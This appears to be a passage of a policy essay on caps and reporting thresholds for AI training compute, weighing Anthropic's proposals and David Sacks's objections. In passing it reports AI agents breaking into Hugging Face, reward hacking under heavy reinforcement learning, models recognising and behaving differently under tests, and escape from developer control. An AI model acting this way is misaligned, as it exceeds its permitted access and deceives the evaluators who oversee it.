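A cap on single runs could free up compute for research. A company with enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP could instead use them for ten experiments of 10^25 FLOP or a hundred of 10^24. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

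Stronger teacher models would be harder to replace under a cap, because no developer could train a new model like Llama 4 Behemoth to teach smaller ones. Existing large models could still serve as teachers where the rules allowed it, but the benefit would shrink as their students caught up. It is hard to tell how much this would lower g. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, so the estimate of six doesn't depend directly on distillation, though some developers don't disclose whether they used it.

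AI systems could also take over more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that work on better algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic also expects progress to speed up for this reason, even if training runs don't grow much. A cap on training would not stop people from using existing models for this work.

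In the first two or three years, a cap at 10^25 FLOP would probably do little to slow the search for better methods. Later, the lack of new teacher models and of experiments above the cap would slow it more.

### The 2026 dispute over a reporting threshold

During a debate over where American law should set its compute threshold, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan and McCandlish argue that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Yet since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American reporting threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

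The two positions are compatible because, if capable models need less compute, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses more of them and a lower one would catch some of those. McCandlish says that reliance on the higher threshold had already left one serious incident outside the rules, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He also wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as the size of its training run.

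24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which became public in October, classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The bill would not block a model for its compute alone. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would test frontier models and report serious dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

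David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objects to the threshold because he thinks the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. In late November he added that the costs would fall hardest on small developers, because large ones can absorb them more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

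Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermines that comparison, since some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. But the concern about small companies is sound. MIRI's estimates imply that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost under $3 million in five years. By then, many start-ups could cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier.

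A threshold on company size could prevent this. California's law already reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, and IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as applying to large developers. If the final bill defines "large" by revenue or spending, most of Sacks's objection no longer applies. But a small company with a dangerous model would escape the duties.

Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its products cause. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU has already adopted strict rules of this kind, which take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't depend on compute, so it covers a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP as fully as one trained with 3×10^26. But it works mainly after harm has happened, and a company can't pay for damage larger than its assets.

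### Arguments for and against a cap

The same evidence counts against both a cap at 10^25 FLOP and a high reporting threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even while doing research at full speed. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic improvements, assuming that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough for dangerous use, a secret project is easier to run, and as another commenter in the thread points out, the pause could not last as long.

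Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that training Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that the better methods of 2026 cut that to about a third. On those figures, matching Fable 5 today would take 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. His figures are uncertain, but even if matching Fable 5 now takes only 5×10^25 FLOP, models trained under the cap could not match it for another 11 to 18 months.

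Supporters of a cap can also argue that it slows the most advanced models even if it doesn't stop them. The equation from Ho and colleagues gives an idea of how much. They found that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale, of which better methods alone would supply about 0.3. Cutting a developer from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would lose

0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 points

or about eight months of progress at the usual pace. Progress would then continue at a little over half its former speed, so the delay would grow by five or six months each year. After five years, models trained under the cap would be about three years behind where they would otherwise have been. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because the estimate for better methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. If algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, as Kaplan says, the delay would be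 at the shorter end.

That time could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer, but it would not by itself make any particular ability permanently unreachable. To do that, governments would have to lower the cap as methods improved. A cap that keeps capability constant must fall by a factor of g each year:

| Years after the cap begins | Cap at g = 3 | Cap at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
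| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^22 | 1.3×10^21 |

At 40% utilization, a single H100 performs 1.3×10^21 operations in about 38 days. Inspectors could not watch every such chip, and a cap that low would forbid much harmless work. Lowering the cap might slow progress, since some methods improve results only at larger scale, but it can't be enough on its own.

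For this reason, some proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty and Aguirre's plan, also limit research or the use of models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every use of their chips for auditors, and Dean and Larsen think the auditors could keep the error to about 6%. Such a limit directly affects g, which a cap on single runs barely affects. The limit is harder to enforce than a cap, because auditors have to decide which research counts as making models more capable.

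Kaplan also objects to limits that cover only pretraining. If developers can't build a stronger pretrained model, they may put a weaker one through much heavier reinforcement learning. Small mistakes in the rewards can then teach the model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan regards this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. His argument applies less directly to a cap that also counts post-training, but developers under such a cap would still have some reason to shift towards reinforcement learning, because it uses relatively few FLOP for the time it takes.

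### What a reporting threshold at 10^25 would do

A reporting threshold changes whether a regulator learns about a model early and whether anyone has to test it. It doesn't forbid any training, so every assistant remains available and developers can still train models with any dangerous ability.

An American threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover some Claude models that the present one doesn't. It still wouldn't cover DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 or V4-Flash, and whether it covered V4-Pro would depend on how lawyers count post-training. At g = 3 to 6, developers could match the ability of today's 10^26 FLOP models with less than 10^25 FLOP within about one to two years. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more weak models from small companies.

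Capability tests help most with models below the threshold. A government institute such as CAISI can test any open-weight model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and the EU can designate a model as risky based on its capabilities. Tests would also let a harmless model above the threshold avoid some of the duties. Before a model exists, compute is still useful for deciding whom to ask.

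A regulator could base a limit on pretraining loss instead of compute. OpenAI has proposed loss as a basis for limits that developers set themselves, but loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (149 against 137). A limit on loss alone would have restricted the weaker model first. Kaplan therefore recommends keeping loss as an early warning and adding tests of the finished model, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and independent evaluators inside the companies.

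### What a cap at 10^25 would do

Under a cap, developers could still train good general assistants, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. People who use such models to write, translate or program would notice little difference at first. They would lose the newest models' advantages on long and unfamiliar tasks, and would wait longer for each improvement. Whether they could keep using existing models that exceed the cap would depend on the rules.

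Some dangerous abilities are probably already possible under the cap. GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, may have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Other abilities seem to need more. Even Kimi K3, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, was far behind the best American models at attacking the software behind Chrome. A cap imposed now would probably delay new models as skilled as those American ones by a year or more, but it would not affect models already trained. Much less public evidence exists on how much training compute a model needs to help with biological weapons.

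Tests can't replace a cap for someone who believes that training a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in itself, because they are run after training or, at best, partway through it. They could show how quickly models under the cap were gaining dangerous skills, and so when to lower the cap. They could also justify exceptions for larger models with a narrow, harmless purpose. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger.
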